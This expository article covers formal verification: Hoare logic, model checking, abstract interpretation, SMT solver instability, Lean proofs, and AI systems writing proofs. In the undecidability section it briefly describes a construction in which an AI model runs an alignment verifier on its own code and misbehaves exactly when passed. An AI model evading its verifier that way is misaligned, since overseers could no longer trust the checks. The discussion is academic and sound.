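# Formal verification and theorem proving as a route to reliable AI systems

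## What it means to prove a program correct

Formal verification uses machine-checkable mathematical proof to establish that a program, or another formally described system, has a stated property for every input. Chip designers rely on it routinely. Engineers have also applied it to operating systems, compilers, cryptographic protocols and aircraft control software, though most programmers have never used it. AI has renewed interest in the method for two separate reasons. AI systems write a great deal of code that somebody has to trust, and some researchers hope to prove properties of the AI systems themselves.

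*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property. The verifier returns yes or no on whether the property holds, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property.

Here, a *program* is a text in a language whose every construct has an exact meaning, so the program's behaviour can be deduced from the text. A *specification* states precisely what the program must do. It often consists of a *precondition*, which must hold before the code runs, and a *postcondition*, which the code then guarantees. A *proof* is a chain of steps from axioms about the language to the conclusion that the program meets its specification. Each step applies a fixed rule, so another program can check the proof. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a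 proof of something false, and without soundness an accepted proof guarantees nothing.

### Testing some inputs, proving all of them

A short program from Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), one of the founding papers of the field, shows the difference between a test and a proof. It divides x by y using only subtraction and counting, and all its numbers are whole and non-negative:

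```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

When the program ends, q should hold the quotient and r the remainder, so the postcondition is x = r + y·q and r < y.

A tester of a division program tries 17 and 5, gets a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2, tries a few dozen more pairs and is satisfied. Hoare described the programmers of the time as working this way, believing that a program would always work once it had handled a reasonably wide variety of cases. Trying every case is rarely possible. Edsger Dijkstra's *On the reliability of programs* calculates how long it would take to test every case for the multiplication circuit of a university computer that handled 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of such numbers, and at 2¹⁴ multiplications a second the machine would need 30,000 years to try them all. Hardware that does a billion multiplications a second could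 finish that test in about seven months, but current processors multiply 64-bit numbers, and trying all 2¹²⁸ pairs at the same speed would take about 10²² years.

The proof uses only the text of the program, without testing any particular numbers. When the loop starts, r equals x and q is 0, so x = r + y·q holds. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, and since (r − y) + y·(q + 1) = r + y·q, the equation still holds after the pass. It therefore holds after any number of passes, which makes it a *loop invariant*. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, so when it stops, r < y and both halves of the postcondition hold for every x and y.

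If y is 0, each pass subtracts nothing and the loop runs forever. The proof is still valid, because it establishes only that the result is right *if* the program finishes. Hoare was explicit that his rules proved no more than this. To prove that the program does finish, one needs the precondition y > 0, which ensures that r drops by at least 1 on every pass, and the fact that r cannot fall below 0. Without the precondition, this argument fails at y = 0, so attempting it reveals a case that a thousand tests with ordinary divisors would have missed.

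Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* recalls that he allowed an exception for functions with few enough inputs to test every one, because testing them all amounts to a proof. Forty years later, Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, went further and called it a basic mistake to have set proof against testing. Tests had turned out to improve programmers as much as programs, and no proof protects against an error in the specification.

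### The families of tools

The more a tool can prove, the more work its user generally has to do. Program verifiers save some of that work by handing formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data to an *SMT solver*, which searches for values that make a formula true or shows that none exist. Users of a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, build the proof step by step while the system checks it.

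| Family | What it proves | How automatic | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type systems | Certain errors, such as adding a number to a piece of text, never occur | Fully; runs at every compilation | Some annotations; the compiler rejects some harmless programs |
| Abstract interpretation | No run-time errors of a given kind, such as division by zero | Fully | Sorting false alarms from real ones; tuning the analyser |
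| Model checking | A finite model of the system obeys a rule about its behaviour over time | Fully, once the model and the rule exist | Building the model; time and memory grow steeply with its size |
| Solver-backed program verifiers | Code meets its preconditions and postconditions | Largely; the solver finds most of the proof | Writing specifications and loop invariants; working out why the solver failed |
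| Proof assistants | Almost anything that mathematics can state | Traditionally little | Long expert labour, which AI systems are starting to take over |

A model checker explores every state that a system can reach. Suppose two programs share a printer and must never print at the same time. Each is idle, has looked and found the printer free, or is printing, so the pair has nine possible states. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about change over time, the rule is G ¬(C₁ ∧ C₂), which means that at every moment, the programs are not both printing. Starting with both programs idle, the checker finds a four-step path that breaks the rule, in which the first program looks, the second looks, the first starts printing, and the second starts printing. This path, called a counterexample, shows an engineer what to repair. If looking and starting to print become one indivisible step, the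 system can reach only three states. The programs are not both printing in any of them, so the completed search proves that the rule holds.

The difficulty is the number of states, since even an n-bit counter has 2ⁿ. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis won the Turing Award for inventing model checking, and their award lecture, *Model Checking* (2009), calls this "state explosion" the method's major problem. Checkers that list states one by one can handle about a million. From 1987, compact representations of whole sets of states raised the limit beyond 10²⁰ for some designs, and later refinements raised it beyond 10¹²⁰. Hardware has benefited more than software, which tends to have a less regular structure.

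Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot invented in the 1970s, replaces exact values with safe approximations. As Patrick Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, the method examines a superset of the possible executions, so it can report errors that never happen, whereas testing examines only a subset and can miss errors. Suppose x lies between −10 and 10, and a program computes y = x·x and then 100/(y + 1). A simple analyser tracks only the lowest and highest value of each variable. It multiplies the range of x by itself, gets −100 to 100 for y, and warns that y + 1 may be zero. The warning is a false alarm, because a square is never negative. Adding a rule for squares narrows the range of y + 1 to between 1 and 101, which shows that the division is safe for every x in the range. The analyser Astrée combines many such refinements, and its best-known success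 is with Airbus control software.

### What no tool can decide

False alarms and the need for human help come partly from a mathematical limit that better tools cannot remove. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. If such a program H existed, one could write a program D that runs H on D's own text and does the opposite of H's answer, looping for ever if H answers "stops" and stopping if H answers "runs for ever". Whatever H answers about D is wrong, so H cannot exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same construction to a verifier of AI systems, showing that a model that runs the verifier on its own code can misbehave exactly when the verifier has passed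 it.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1951 to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, a tool that could decide whether any given program always returns the right quotient and remainder for a positive divisor could also solve the halting problem. To test whether a program A stops on input i, we could write a new program that first runs A on i, discards the result, and then divides correctly. The new program is a correct divider exactly when A stops on i, so checking it with the tool would settle whether A stops. Since no program can solve the halting problem, no such tool exists.

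The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memories are finite and one could in principle check all their states. This is of limited practical help because, as Melo and colleagues observe, even a megabit of memory allows 2^1,000,000 states.

Rice's theorem rules out a single automatic method that gives the right answer for every program, so each family of tools gives up part of that goal. Abstract interpretation can raise false alarms, model checking is limited to finite models, and type systems reject programs that do not fit a disciplined form. With program verifiers and proof assistants, a person or an AI system supplies the parts of the proof that the tool cannot find. Checking a finished proof, unlike finding one, is a mechanical task that always ends. People also do not need to verify arbitrary programs. Dijkstra proposed looking for a class of "intellectually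 manageable programs" that people could write with the proof in mind, instead of trying to prove correct whatever programs they happened to write.

The same disagreement has returned over AI. Melo and colleagues side with Dijkstra. They argue that no method can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned with a given standard, but that developers can build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems from proved parts. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It concedes that a proof may be possible for one fixed, finite system at one moment, but argues that a general AI would modify itself, and that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safety property will survive the next modification.

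That is true of a procedure that must judge every possible successor. A developer could instead refuse any modification that arrives without a proof, though this would also rule out some safe ones. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such restrictions and argues that they sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. How much usefulness a system would lose under them is still an open question, which Rice's theorem does not settle.

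### From hand proofs to AI

The idea of proving programs correct is almost as old as the modern computer. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces it to a 1949 talk by Turing. Turing compared the task to checking a long addition, which is much easier if the column totals are on the page, and suggested that programmers similarly write down what should be true at intermediate points in a program. Robert Floyd arrived at the idea again in 1967 and showed how to turn a program with such notes into logical formulas, now called *verification conditions*, whose truth guarantees that the notes are right. He already hoped that machines would prove these formulas. Two years later, Hoare gave rules for reasoning directly about program text.

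Clarke and colleagues recall that proofs by hand worked for small programs but did not scale to large ones. Progress came from automation and sometimes from expensive mistakes. According to Omohundro's *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015), Intel began to verify its hardware formally after a faulty division circuit in the Pentium chip cost it $475 million. Hoare estimated that faster computers and better proof-finding algorithms had together brought a roughly trillionfold gain between 1969 and 2009. The first large verified systems appeared in the 2000s, including the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel, whose 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years to verify.

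That last figure, from Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains why formal verification stayed rare. For most software, bugs cost less than proofs. Kleppmann expects AI to make proofs both cheaper and more valuable. Language models can write the proofs, and mistakes in them do little harm because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. The models also produce more code than people want to review line by line, which increases the need for machine-checked guarantees. People would still have to make sure that the specification describes what they want.

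## Verifiers that hand the proof to an automatic solver

Dafny, Verus and SPARK are program verifiers that leave most of the proving to an SMT solver. The programmer annotates the code with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. If the solver can prove the resulting formulas, the programmer never has to look at a proof.

Dafny is its own language, with specifications built into the syntax, and its compiler translates verified programs into C#, Java, Go and other languages. Verus works on programs in Rust, a language for low-level software, and does all its checking before the program runs, according to its documentation. SPARK is a restricted version of Ada, a language common in aviation and rail, without the features that are hard to reason about. SPARK programmers can also compile their annotations into run-time checks, so they can at least test the ones they have not proved.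 Ordinary integers in Dafny have no upper limit, whereas Verus and SPARK also require a proof that the machine's fixed-size numbers never overflow.

### From annotated code to formulas

All three tools build on the rules Hoare published in 1969. A *Hoare triple*, written {P} C {Q}, means that if P holds before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. For example, {x = 4} x := x + 1 {x = 5} is true.

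In the 1970s Dijkstra turned the checking of triples into a calculation. The *weakest precondition* wp(C, Q) is the least demanding condition under which C is certain to end with Q true. The triple {P} C {Q} therefore holds if P implies wp(C, Q). A verifier computes this condition by starting from the postcondition and working backwards through the code, with one rule for each kind of statement:

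- Assignment: wp(x := e, Q) is Q with e written in place of x. If x > 10 must hold after x := x + 1, then x + 1 > 10 must hold before it.
- Sequence: wp(C₁; C₂, Q) = wp(C₁, wp(C₂, Q)). The tool handles the last statement first.
- Branch: wp(if B then C₁ else C₂, Q) = (B ⇒ wp(C₁, Q)) ∧ (¬B ⇒ wp(C₂, Q)). Each arm must lead to Q whenever the program takes it.
- Loop: for "while B do C" with a loop invariant I, the tool uses I itself as the precondition. It must then also prove I ∧ B ⇒ wp(C, I), so that each pass preserves I, and I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q, so that I gives the desired result when the loop stops.

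Only the loop rule needs help from the programmer. Working backwards through a loop one pass at a time might never end, because the number of passes can depend on the input. An invariant covers all the passes at once, but the programmer has to find it, which is usually the hardest part of using these tools.

Where one procedure calls another, the verifier proves that the called procedure's precondition holds and then assumes its postcondition, without looking at its code. This lets the verifier check a large program one procedure at a time. In principle, it also means that changing one procedure's code doesn't affect the proofs of the others, as long as its specification stays the same.

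### A division program, from annotations to proof

Hoare's division program is an example of how the rules apply. Hoare allowed only non-negative numbers, but the variables here can hold any integer, so the program's author has to state and prove that the remainder is not negative.

```
divide(a, b) returns (q, r)
    requires a ≥ 0 and b > 0
    ensures  a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b

    q := 0
    r := a
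    while r ≥ b
        invariant a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0
        decreases r
    do
        r := r − b
        q := q + 1
```

The keyword "requires" introduces the precondition, and "ensures" the postcondition. The tool uses this text to generate verification conditions for the loop's entry, each pass and its exit, and another for termination.

On entry, the invariant must hold. Working backwards through r := a, the tool writes a in place of r and gets a = q·b + a ∧ a ≥ 0. Going back through q := 0 replaces q by 0. The precondition has to imply the result:

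a ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0 ⇒ a = 0·b + a ∧ a ≥ 0

The equation is true for all numbers, and the precondition includes a ≥ 0. With a = 17 and b = 5, the condition is 17 = 0·5 + 17 and 17 ≥ 0.

For preservation, the tool works backwards through the loop body, writing q + 1 in place of q and then r − b in place of r:

a = q·b + r ∧ r ≥ 0 ∧ r ≥ b ⇒ a = (q + 1)·b + (r − b) ∧ r − b ≥ 0

As in Hoare's proof, (q + 1)·b + (r − b) equals q·b + r, which equals a. The second part, r − b ≥ 0, follows from r ≥ b, which is true whenever the program enters the loop body.

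The exit condition applies when r ≥ b is false:

a = q·b + r ∧ r ≥ 0 ∧ r < b ⇒ a = q·b + r ∧ 0 ≤ r < b

Everything on the right already appears on the left. For 17 and 5, the program passes through these states:

| Moment | q | r | q·b + r | Does the loop continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On entry | 0 | 17 | 17 | Yes, 17 ≥ 5 |
| After pass 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 | Yes, 12 ≥ 5 |
| After pass 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 | Yes, 7 ≥ 5 |
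| After pass 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 | No, 2 < 5 |

Given the line "decreases r", the tool tries to prove termination by showing that r shrinks on every pass and never falls below 0. The invariant gives r ≥ 0, and r − b < r follows from b > 0, which stays true because the loop never changes b.

Now suppose that the programmer forgets r ≥ 0 and gives only a = q·b + r as the invariant. The entry and preservation conditions still hold, and so does termination, since r ≥ b and b > 0 keep r positive inside the loop. The exit condition fails:

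a = q·b + r ∧ r < b ⇒ a = q·b + r ∧ 0 ≤ r < b

With a = 17 and b = 5, q = 4 and r = −3 satisfy the left side, because 4·5 − 3 = 17 and −3 < 5. They violate the right side, because r is negative. The program never reaches this state, since it stops at q = 3 and r = 2, but the loop rule discards everything about the loop except the invariant, and the weakened invariant allows it. The verifier therefore rejects a correct program, and the programmer has to work out whether the code or the annotation is wrong. Putting r ≥ 0 back in the invariant excludes this state.

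### How the solver searches

A verification condition has the form "assumptions imply goal". It is valid exactly when no values make the assumptions true and the goal false, so the verifier uses the solver to search for such values. If the solver establishes that there are none, it returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), which means the condition is proved. If it finds some, such as q = 4 and r = −3, they are a counterexample. The solver can also return "unknown" or run out of time.

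The search combines two kinds of reasoning. A propositional solver treats each elementary statement as a switch that is either true or false, ignoring what the statement means. *Theory solvers* then check whether the chosen settings make sense together in arithmetic, say, or in the theory of arrays. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, illustrate this with a small formula:

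x < 0 ∧ y < 0 ∧ (x + y > 0 ∨ x·y < 0)

The propositional solver must make x < 0 and y < 0 true, because the formula requires both. It must also make either x + y > 0 or x·y < 0 true. Suppose it tries x + y > 0 first. The arithmetic solver reports a conflict, because two negative numbers cannot have a positive sum. The propositional solver then makes x + y > 0 false, which forces x·y < 0 to be true. The arithmetic solver reports another conflict, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. No choices remain, so the answer is "unsat". On larger formulas, the solver also records which combination of settings caused each conflict, so that it does not try that combination again.

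If a formula contains only sums, comparisons, and the connectives "and", "or" and "not", this method always reaches the right answer, though it can take very long. Formulas that multiply two unknowns are harder, since no algorithm can decide every formula about whole numbers with multiplication. The division program contains such a product, q·b, but the solver only has to multiply out a bracket to handle it.

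*Quantifiers*, which make a statement about every value of a variable, cause more trouble in practice, and specifications use them often. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Verus function that goes through a list a and keeps an upper bound, ub, on the numbers it has read. The loop's invariant is that every element before position i is at most ub. If a[i] is larger than ub, the loop body raises ub to a[i].

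To show that a pass preserves the invariant, the solver assumes the opposite, that some position j up to and including i holds a number above the new bound. The propositional solver splits this into two cases. If j comes before i, the old invariant applies to j, so a[j] is at most the old bound and hence at most the new one. Otherwise, j = i by arithmetic, and the new bound is at least a[i] by construction. Both cases contradict the assumption. The solver needs a heuristic only to apply the old invariant, a statement about infinitely many possible positions, to this particular j.

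### Why quantifiers require guesswork

A solver cannot try every value of a quantified variable, and no algorithm can decide all formulas that mix quantifiers, functions and arithmetic. Verifiers therefore attach a *pattern* to each quantified statement, also called a trigger. When an expression that fits the pattern turns up in the search, the solver substitutes the matching value into the statement. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, explain the process with three assertions:

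- for every x, f(x + 1) > f(x)
- f(0) > 0
- f(3) < 0

The assertions contradict one another, because f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0. The expression f(0) matches the pattern f(x), so the solver substitutes 0 for x. This produces f(1), which also matches and leads to f(2), and so on up to the contradiction at f(3). Without the third assertion there would be no contradiction, and the solver could keep substituting forever. Solvers therefore limit the length of such chains and return "unknown" when they reach the limit. Too low a limit can make the solver miss proofs that exist, while too many substitutions use up the available time.

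Patterns also explain why these tools sometimes need help with facts that seem obvious. *Dissect-and-Restore*, a 2025 paper on AI-assisted verification in Dafny, reports that when a proof compares the size of a set B with that of its subset A, Dafny needs the programmer to add the assertion |A − B| = 0. This means that A has no elements outside B, which adds no new information, but the assertion gives the solver an expression that the right pattern can match.

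### Proofs that break after harmless edits

The solver's heuristics depend on details that don't affect whether a formula is true, such as variable names and the order of assertions. Renaming a variable can cause a proof that used to take a second to fail. Users call this *proof instability*, and it is the main weakness of solver-backed verifiers.

Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, measured how common this instability is. They collected 17,043 queries, the formulas sent to a solver, from six finished projects, most of them written in Dafny or a similar language called F*. They renamed symbols or reordered assertions in each query without changing its meaning, and they also changed the solver's random seed, testing 60 variants for each kind of change. They ran these on Z3, the solver most such verifiers rely on, and called a query unstable if Z3 could prove some of its variants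 but not others. With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of all the queries were unstable, as were 5.0% of those in the worst project.

Those percentages are low, but large projects send the solver thousands of queries. In one of the six projects, a database, 155 of the 5,325 queries were unstable. Raising the time limit from 60 to 150 seconds left the unstable share about the same in the two projects where the researchers tried it.

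Solver updates also break proofs. In three of the six projects, queries were notably less stable under newer versions of Z3. Zhou and colleagues found 285 queries that were stable under a 2019 version and unstable under a 2020 version, and traced 192 of these to two small changes in Z3's code. Both changes affected how Z3 orders the alternatives in an "or" statement.

Verus does better, with a rate of 1% for queries from its projects, according to *Instability Track for SMT-COMP* by Shah, Zhou and colleagues (2025). Both this rate and the 2.6% come from finished software, whose developers had already repaired the worst cases, so Shah and colleagues expect more instability during development. *Sundance*, also by Shah and colleagues, reports that updating the solver Z3 from 4.12.5 to 4.16.0 broke proofs in Verus's standard library, its tests and six other projects. A change to the verifier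 can also make AI tools worse at writing proofs. *ExVerus* (2026) reports that one tool's success rate fell from 75.33% to 52.7% on a newer Verus, because its prompts were tied to the old error messages and the new version was stricter.

Switching to another solver is difficult because developers adjust their code until Z3 accepts it. *Mariposa* converted one project's queries for the solver cvc5, which solved only about 14% of them. *Sundance* presents a newer solver with 13,612 lines of code, compared with Z3's 519,367. It came closer to Z3, solving 90.2% of 4,086 Verus queries within a minute. Z3 solved 99.8%, but every query came from a project already verified with Z3. The smaller solver would let a verifier's developers control when the solver changes, but the evaluation did not test its stability.

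### Whether instability can be cured

Cebeci and colleagues conjecture that most of the instability users experience comes from ordinary engineering faults rather than directly from undecidability, which engineers could only work around. In their 2025 study, they examined 11 queries on which Z3 was unstable and found a specific, repairable cause for each. Six involved bugs in Z3, two involved unsuitable settings, and three arose because verifier developers had misunderstood how Z3 treats patterns.

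One of the unsuitable settings was a limit on chains of substitutions. A Dafny program stated the values of several powers of two, up to 2⁶⁴, and Z3 had to derive them from the rule that each power is twice the one before. Dafny's limit allowed only 32 applications of the rule in a row. Z3 still succeeded in runs where it happened to calculate the smaller powers first and could reuse the results. Doubling the limit made the proof reliable.

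The misunderstanding about patterns shows up in a query with two assertions, "A(0) or B(0)" and "for every x, neither A(x) nor B(x)", where the second has the pattern A(x). Substituting 0 for x in the second assertion contradicts the first. If Z3 first makes A(0) true, A(0) matches the pattern, so Z3 makes the substitution and finds the contradiction. If it first makes B(0) true, the first assertion is already satisfied, so Z3 treats A(0) as irrelevant, never makes the substitution and returns "unknown". If Z3 chooses between the two at random, it fails half the time.

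The researchers did not choose the 11 queries systematically. Some came from a verifier that team members had built, others from bug reports, and three from the simpler queries in the *Mariposa* collection. The results show that instability can have curable causes, but not what share of all cases is curable. Diagnosing each query also took several person-days, after months of training.

Their follow-up gives stronger support. Several chains of substitutions can lead to the same expression, and the depth Z3 recorded for it depended on which chain Z3 explored first. The search order could therefore determine whether a necessary substitution fell within the limit. Cebeci and colleagues changed Z3 to keep the smallest depth it finds, and Z3 has included the change since version 5.0. They tested it on 5,500 variants of 55 queries, most of them known to be unstable. "Unknown" answers fell from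 489 to 29, but timeouts fell only from 1,813 to 1,779, so about a third of the variants still failed.

Other work reduces instability by changing the queries sent to the solver. A query usually carries thousands of background facts about the language and other parts of the program, most of which the proof does not need. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024), in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, attribute 78% of the instability in the queries they studied to such irrelevant facts. Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Cazamariposas*, compared successful and failed runs of 615 unstable queries. In 61% of the queries a single quantified formula caused the instability, and their tool found a repair for 70%. They also report that when another group tried rewriting all queries into a standard form, instability fell by 20% in one project, rose by 76% in another and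 rose slightly overall.

Harder proofs may still be more fragile. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, shuffled the assertions in queries from other kinds of tools, including model checkers. Z3 was unstable on 8% of randomly chosen model-checking queries and on 29% of queries selected because at least one of two solvers had timed out on them.

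### Pass or fail as feedback for an AI

An AI system that writes proofs through repeated attempts relies mainly on the solver's answer to decide what to try next. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, argues that a bare pass or fail gives an AI system "nothing to learn from and no way to guide the search". He wants AI systems to build proofs in small steps and to receive a list of what remains to be proved after each step. He adds that a process is not reproducible if its proofs break whenever the solver changes.

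De Moura helped create Z3 and founded Lean, a proof assistant that works in the stepwise way he recommends, so he has experience of both approaches but also an interest in Lean's success. According to a 2026 presentation from the Lean project, small edits to code kept breaking Z3's proofs of whole programs, and de Moura started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic and interactive proving.

His description fits a timeout or an "unknown" better than it fits other failures. Verifiers normally point to the annotation they could not prove, and a counterexample can reveal much more. An AI system that receives q = 4 and r = −3 for the division program can see that the invariant allows negative remainders. *ExVerus* uses such counterexamples to repair failed Verus proofs. When the answer is "unknown", the code may be wrong, the invariant may be too weak, or the solver may have missed a proof. An AI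 system that cannot tell these apart may waste attempts rewriting correct code.

In return, these tools find far more of the proof by themselves. For the upper-bound function, the programmer supplies one invariant. Verus turns the preservation condition into a query of about 6,000 lines, most of them background facts, and the solver proves it without further help. In a proof assistant, a person, an AI system or some other automation has to supply the corresponding steps. An AI system using a proof assistant therefore has to write more to complete a proof, but it also gets more to learn from when a proof fails.

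The choice may become less stark, since developers are now building solver-style automation inside proof assistants. Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier that runs inside Lean, used to be about three times slower than Dafny. After its developers moved it to a new framework, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks and competitive on the other three, according to preliminary results from the Lean project.

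## Proof assistants and the small program that checks their proofs

Anyone who relies on a solver-backed verifier has to trust the solver, which in Z3's case is half a million lines of code. Proof assistants reduce the amount of code users have to trust by separating finding a proof from checking it. A person or an AI system builds the proof with *tactics*, commands that close a proof goal or reduce it to simpler ones. In Lean and Rocq, the tactics produce a complete proof in a small formal language, and a separate program called the *kernel* checks every step.

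A tactic can therefore be complicated, experimental or even faulty. It may fail or waste time, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted as long as the kernel is sound. De Moura (2026) writes in *Why Lean?* that users need to trust only the kernel, not Lean's developers or their automation. Kernels have had bugs too, but Lean can export its proofs for several independently written kernels to recheck.

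### A proof by induction, goal by goal

A short theorem about lists shows how this works. In Lean, `[]` is the empty list, `x :: xs` is the list that starts with x and continues with the list xs, and `++` joins two lists. Two equations define the length of a list, and two more define joining:

```
length []        = 0                     (length_nil)
length (x :: xs) = length xs + 1         (length_cons)
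[] ++ ys         = ys                    (nil_append)
(x :: xs) ++ ys  = x :: (xs ++ ys)       (cons_append)
```

The theorem states that the length of two joined lists is the sum of their lengths. Its proof in Lean uses two tactics, `induction` and `rw`, which rewrites the goal with a known equation:

```
open List

theorem length_join {α : Type} (xs ys : List α) :
    length (xs ++ ys) = length xs + length ys := by
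  induction xs with
  | nil => rw [nil_append, length_nil, Nat.zero_add]
  | cons x xs ih =>
    rw [cons_append, length_cons, length_cons, ih, Nat.add_right_comm]
```

The `induction` tactic replaces the original goal with two new ones. The first is the theorem for the empty list. The second is the theorem for x :: xs, and here the user may assume that it already holds for the shorter list xs. This assumption has the name `ih`, for induction hypothesis:

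length (xs ++ ys) = length xs + length ys

After each step, Lean displays what remains to be proved:

| Case | Step | Goal after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | `induction xs` | length ([] ++ ys) = length [] + length ys |
| | `nil_append` | length ys = length [] + length ys |
| | `length_nil` | length ys = 0 + length ys |
| | `Nat.zero_add` | length ys = length ys, which Lean closes |
| Longer list | `induction xs` | length ((x :: xs) ++ ys) = length (x :: xs) + length ys |
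| | `cons_append` | length (x :: (xs ++ ys)) = length (x :: xs) + length ys |
| | `length_cons`, twice | length (xs ++ ys) + 1 = (length xs + 1) + length ys |
| | `ih` | (length xs + length ys) + 1 = (length xs + 1) + length ys |
| | `Nat.add_right_comm` | Both sides are the same, and Lean closes the goal |

If the user leaves out the last step, Lean reports the goal in the row above it, which shows that the proof still needs a fact about the order of addition.

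### What the kernel receives

The kernels of Lean and Rocq are type checkers. In an ordinary programming language, 3 has the type "number", and the compiler checks that a function expecting a number gets one. Lean and Rocq extend this to logic through a correspondence that logicians call *propositions as types*. Each proposition is a type, the values of that type are its proofs, and proving the proposition means constructing such a value:

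- A proof of "P and Q" is a pair, made of a proof of P and a proof of Q.
- A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.
- A proof of "P(n) for every n" is a function that turns any value n into a proof of P(n).

For example, a user can prove "if P and Q, then Q and P" by writing a function that swaps the two parts of a pair. The proof is complete once the kernel confirms that the function has the required type.

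The tactics in the list theorem build a larger function, which in outline is:

```
fun xs ys => List.rec base step xs
```

`List.rec` is the induction principle for lists. Here `base` is a proof of the theorem for the empty list, and `step` is a function that turns a proof for any list xs into a proof for x :: xs. For the list [7, 8, 9], the whole function starts from `base` and applies `step` three times. The kernel works out the types of `base` and `step`, then checks that they fit `List.rec` and that the type of the result is the theorem as stated. This check does not depend on which tactics produced the function. If a faulty tactic had used the theorem for x :: xs to prove itself, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the proof.

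Isabelle's kernel follows a different design, which Robin Milner and colleagues developed in the 1970s for a system called LCF. In Isabelle, "theorem" is a protected data type in the programming language ML. ML's type checker ensures that only the kernel's functions can create a value of this type, and each of these functions carries out a basic operation of the logic. For example, one function takes the theorems "P implies Q" and "P" and returns the theorem "Q". Tactics can call these functions in any order. Since the kernel checks each step as it happens, Isabelle does not have to store the whole proof, which saves memory. However, a second checker cannot check the proof afterwards unless the user has told Isabelle to record it.

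### Getting ordinary code into the logic

A proof assistant can only prove things about objects defined in its own logic, so a program must first be expressed in that logic. This is easiest when the program is written in Lean, which is also a programming language with a compiler. The function `length` is a program that Lean can run, and the theorem above is directly about it. According to Lean's release notes (2026), version 4.34 added experimental "requires", "ensures" and "invariant" clauses in September 2026, so a Lean program with loops can now look much like a Dafny one.

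For Rust, a tool called Aeneas translates existing code into Lean. A companion program, Charon, first extracts a simplified form of the code from the Rust compiler. Aeneas then turns each function into a mathematical function with no memory or pointers. Rust's ownership rules make this possible, because while one part of a program holds a reference through which it can change a value, no other part can touch that value. As *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) explains, Aeneas can therefore replace the reference with a value that goes in and a value that comes out. This Rust function adds 1 to a number in place:

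```
fn add_one(x: &mut u32) { *x += 1; }
```

In simplified notation, its Lean translation is:

```
def add_one (x : U32) : Result U32 := x + 1
```

A `Result` is either "ok" with a value, "fail" where the Rust program would stop with an error, or "div" where it would run forever. The type `u32` holds numbers up to 4,294,967,295, so adding one to that maximum overflows and the translation returns "fail". A proof that `add_one` succeeds therefore requires the precondition that x is below the maximum.

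*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) examines seven translated programs that use only ordinary loops, arrays and fixed-size integers. Even for programs this simple, the proofs have to deal with overflow, array bounds, termination and the values that each loop carries from one pass to the next, and one of the seven remained unproved. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) points out that Verus users write their annotations into the Rust source, while with Aeneas the proofs stay in separate Lean files and the source needs no changes.

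The guarantee applies to the Rust program only if the translation preserves the program's meaning. The original Aeneas paper of 2022 claimed that its analysis of references was sound without proving it, and *Sound Borrow-Checking for Rust via Symbolic Semantics* (2024) set out to justify that claim. Aeneas also cannot translate all Rust code. *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, by Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of work, lists calls to outside libraries and some generic functions (which work with many types) as gaps. The pipeline also excludes code marked "unsafe", for which Rust's compiler does not enforce all its usual rules. Where production code used unsupported features, the company's engineers rewrote the mathematical core in simpler Rust and verified that instead. The proof then covers the rewritten version, and someone still has to make sure that this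 version matches the original.

Engineers can also verify machine code by defining the processor in the logic. The model describes the processor's registers and memory and how each instruction changes them. Engineers can then prove what state a given sequence of instructions will produce. Kraken, a project that began after a hackathon in December 2025, is building such a model in Lean for x64, the instruction set of most PCs and servers. Proofs about machine code do not depend on a compiler being correct, but they take many more steps than proofs about source code.

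### Why long programs overwhelmed proof assistants

Tools such as Dafny generate verification conditions with ordinary, unverified code, which can be fast. When a proof assistant generates them with tactics, each step must also produce a piece of proof for the kernel to check, and for a long time this scaled badly. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports on Rocq proofs about C code, where the proof for one function can run to thousands of lines. Processing a single file can take hours and up to 20 gigabytes of memory.

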